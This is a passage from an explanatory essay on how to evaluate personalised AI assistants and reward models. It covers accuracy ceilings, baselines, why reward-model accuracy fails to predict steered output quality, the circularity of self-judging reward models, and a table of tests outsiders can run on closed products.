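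The upper limit on how accurately a model can predict a person's choices can be higher than the rate at which the person repeats them. Suppose people make the same choice 75% of the time when they see the same pair again. If each choice independently matches their usual preference with probability p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75, which makes p about 0.85. A perfect model of the person could therefore predict about 85% of their choices. If a pooled model already predicts 66%, personalisation can add at most about 19 percentage points.

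In Dong and colleagues' comparison of personalisation methods, the gains depended on how much users disagreed. Personalisation helped a great deal in one synthetic dataset, whose designers gave users opposing tastes so that at least one user disagreed with the others on every pair of responses. In a dataset of real judgements about summaries, users were unanimous about half the time and most methods performed about equally. The individual model in *PRISM-X* barely beat pooled training, although it came from the same research as the best overall method in Dong and colleagues' comparison. The two results are compatible because the PRISM participants shared many preferences, while the synthetic users were designed to disagree.

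Two of the three datasets are synthetic, with perfectly consistent users, and the third covers only five people, so we can learn little about ordinary users from the size of the gains. The possible harm to a model's other abilities is more likely to apply elsewhere. When Dong and colleagues trained a reward model further on individuals' preferences, its performance on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. Any test of personalisation should check for such a drop, because an answer that better fits someone's taste can still be less safe or less well reasoned.

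Some headline results compare personalisation only with the default. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents PLUS, which trains a model to write a summary of each user. GPT-4o with a PLUS summary won 72% of comparisons against default GPT-4o. As in the "+8" example, this doesn't show how much of the advantage came from tailoring answers to the individual user. GPT-4o might also have won well over half with another user's summary, or with one sentence about what most people like.

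For reward models, Nam and colleagues compare PLUS with a standard pooled model and report accuracy gains of 11% to 77%. The 77% must be a relative gain, since a pooled model that is right half the time cannot gain 77 percentage points. PLUS's user summaries are in plain text, so a user could read and correct them. But a more accurate reward model helps users only if it leads to better answers.

### From an accurate reward model to a better answer

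In December 2025, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether it does. They used personalised reward models to steer a language model as it wrote, which is cheaper than training a separate assistant for every user. At each step, the system considers the most likely next fragments of text and picks the one with the highest

ln P(fragment) + λ × reward

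where λ sets how much the user's reward model counts. Rezk and colleagues then checked how often this combined score ranked the answer a person preferred above the one they rejected. They call this policy accuracy.

On a dataset of summaries, reward-model accuracy was only weakly related to policy accuracy (Kendall's τ of 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model). Ignoring ties, when two methods were compared, the one with the more accurate reward model also had the higher policy accuracy only 54% to 66% of the time. For example, a method called MPU predicted 76.8% of choices and one called VPL predicted 68.7%, but with the largest language model MPU had the lower policy accuracy, at 55.1% compared with 60.7%. That model scored 64.6% without steering, so both methods lowered its accuracy.

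One likely reason is that reward models learn from finished answers, whereas steering requires scoring unfinished ones. A model can correctly give a high score to a blunt conclusion for a user who prefers one, without predicting which opening words will lead to it. The correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight methods, but one of them, LoRE, did well on both measures, so a good reward model can be useful for steering.

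Rezk and colleagues also tested reward models on PRISM and, like Ryan and colleagues, found that the pooled model was the most accurate. It predicted 64.5% of choices across all the test data from new users, compared with 62.7% for the best personalised model.

Even policy accuracy is measured on answers that someone else has already written. To test newly written answers, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model writes a title for a research paper from its abstract and they compare it with the author's own. None of the ranking measures predicted how closely the titles matched. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, two reward models with accuracies of 85.0% and 65.6% led to titles with the same average score for words shared with the author's title (45.1 out of 100).

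The experiment also showed that one way of testing is circular. When Rezk and colleagues had each reward model judge the answers it had helped to produce, the GenARM model rated its own answers above unsteered ones 100% of the time. But its answers scored slightly lower than the unsteered ones when compared with the authors' titles (43.3 against 44.9). Evaluations of personalised assistants should therefore use ratings or text from the users themselves, or at least a judge that played no part in producing the answers.

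Showing the model examples of the user's earlier choices worked better than steering. A 7-billion-parameter model given the most relevant examples scored 48.9, compared with 46.0 for the best reward model. Some of this gain may not depend on the individual, since any researcher's titles would show the model what a title looks like. Testing the model with another author's examples would show how much. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, a similar use of examples did worst, but they used an older model and asked it to predict choices instead of writing text.

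How closely a generated title resembles the author's own is also an imperfect measure of what the author wants. People often ask an assistant for help because they want something better than they would have written, or something different. Pref-LaMP is therefore a good check on whether a system has learned someone's writing style, but a weaker check on whether it has learned what they like to read.

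### What an outsider can test

Outsiders can run many of these tests on a closed product, because they need only accounts, volunteers and copies of its answers.

| Test | What an outsider can do | What needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Three baselines | Compare personalised answers with unpersonalised ones | Separate pooled training from the rest of the default |
| Person swap | Move written instructions and readable memories between accounts | Swap hidden profiles |
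| Variance shares | Compare several users across the versions on offer | Include withdrawn versions and the settings people really use |
| Request-response slope | Run the whole test | Nothing |
| Fixed settings | Run the whole test, if it starts before the update | Date unannounced changes and rerun old versions |
| Placebo | Show volunteers relabelled answers in a survey | Test the label inside the product |
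| Delayed endorsement | Follow volunteers and tell them what is publicly known | Disclose what the system inferred and reach people who left |

In the worked example, an outsider could measure the 2 points that come from a profile by comparing a personalised chat with a temporary one. Swapping in another person's profile would then show how much of that effect depends on the profile belonging to the right person. The outsider couldn't measure the 6 points that come from pooled ratings, because the product's default already includes those ratings and the developer doesn't offer a version without them.

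The developer's logs would help with the rare cases and small effects that volunteers cannot reveal, but they mostly record behaviour, which can be a poor guide to what people like. In *PRISM-X*, people's ratings and their bids for a subscription identified the same favourite model 72.3% of the time. Measures of behaviour, such as which model a person spoke to first and how much they typed, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four models. A developer that relied on its logs alone could therefore conclude that personalisation was working when people were only typing more. It would get more reliable evidence by asking a random sample of users to compare answers generated with their own profile, a stranger's profile and no profile.
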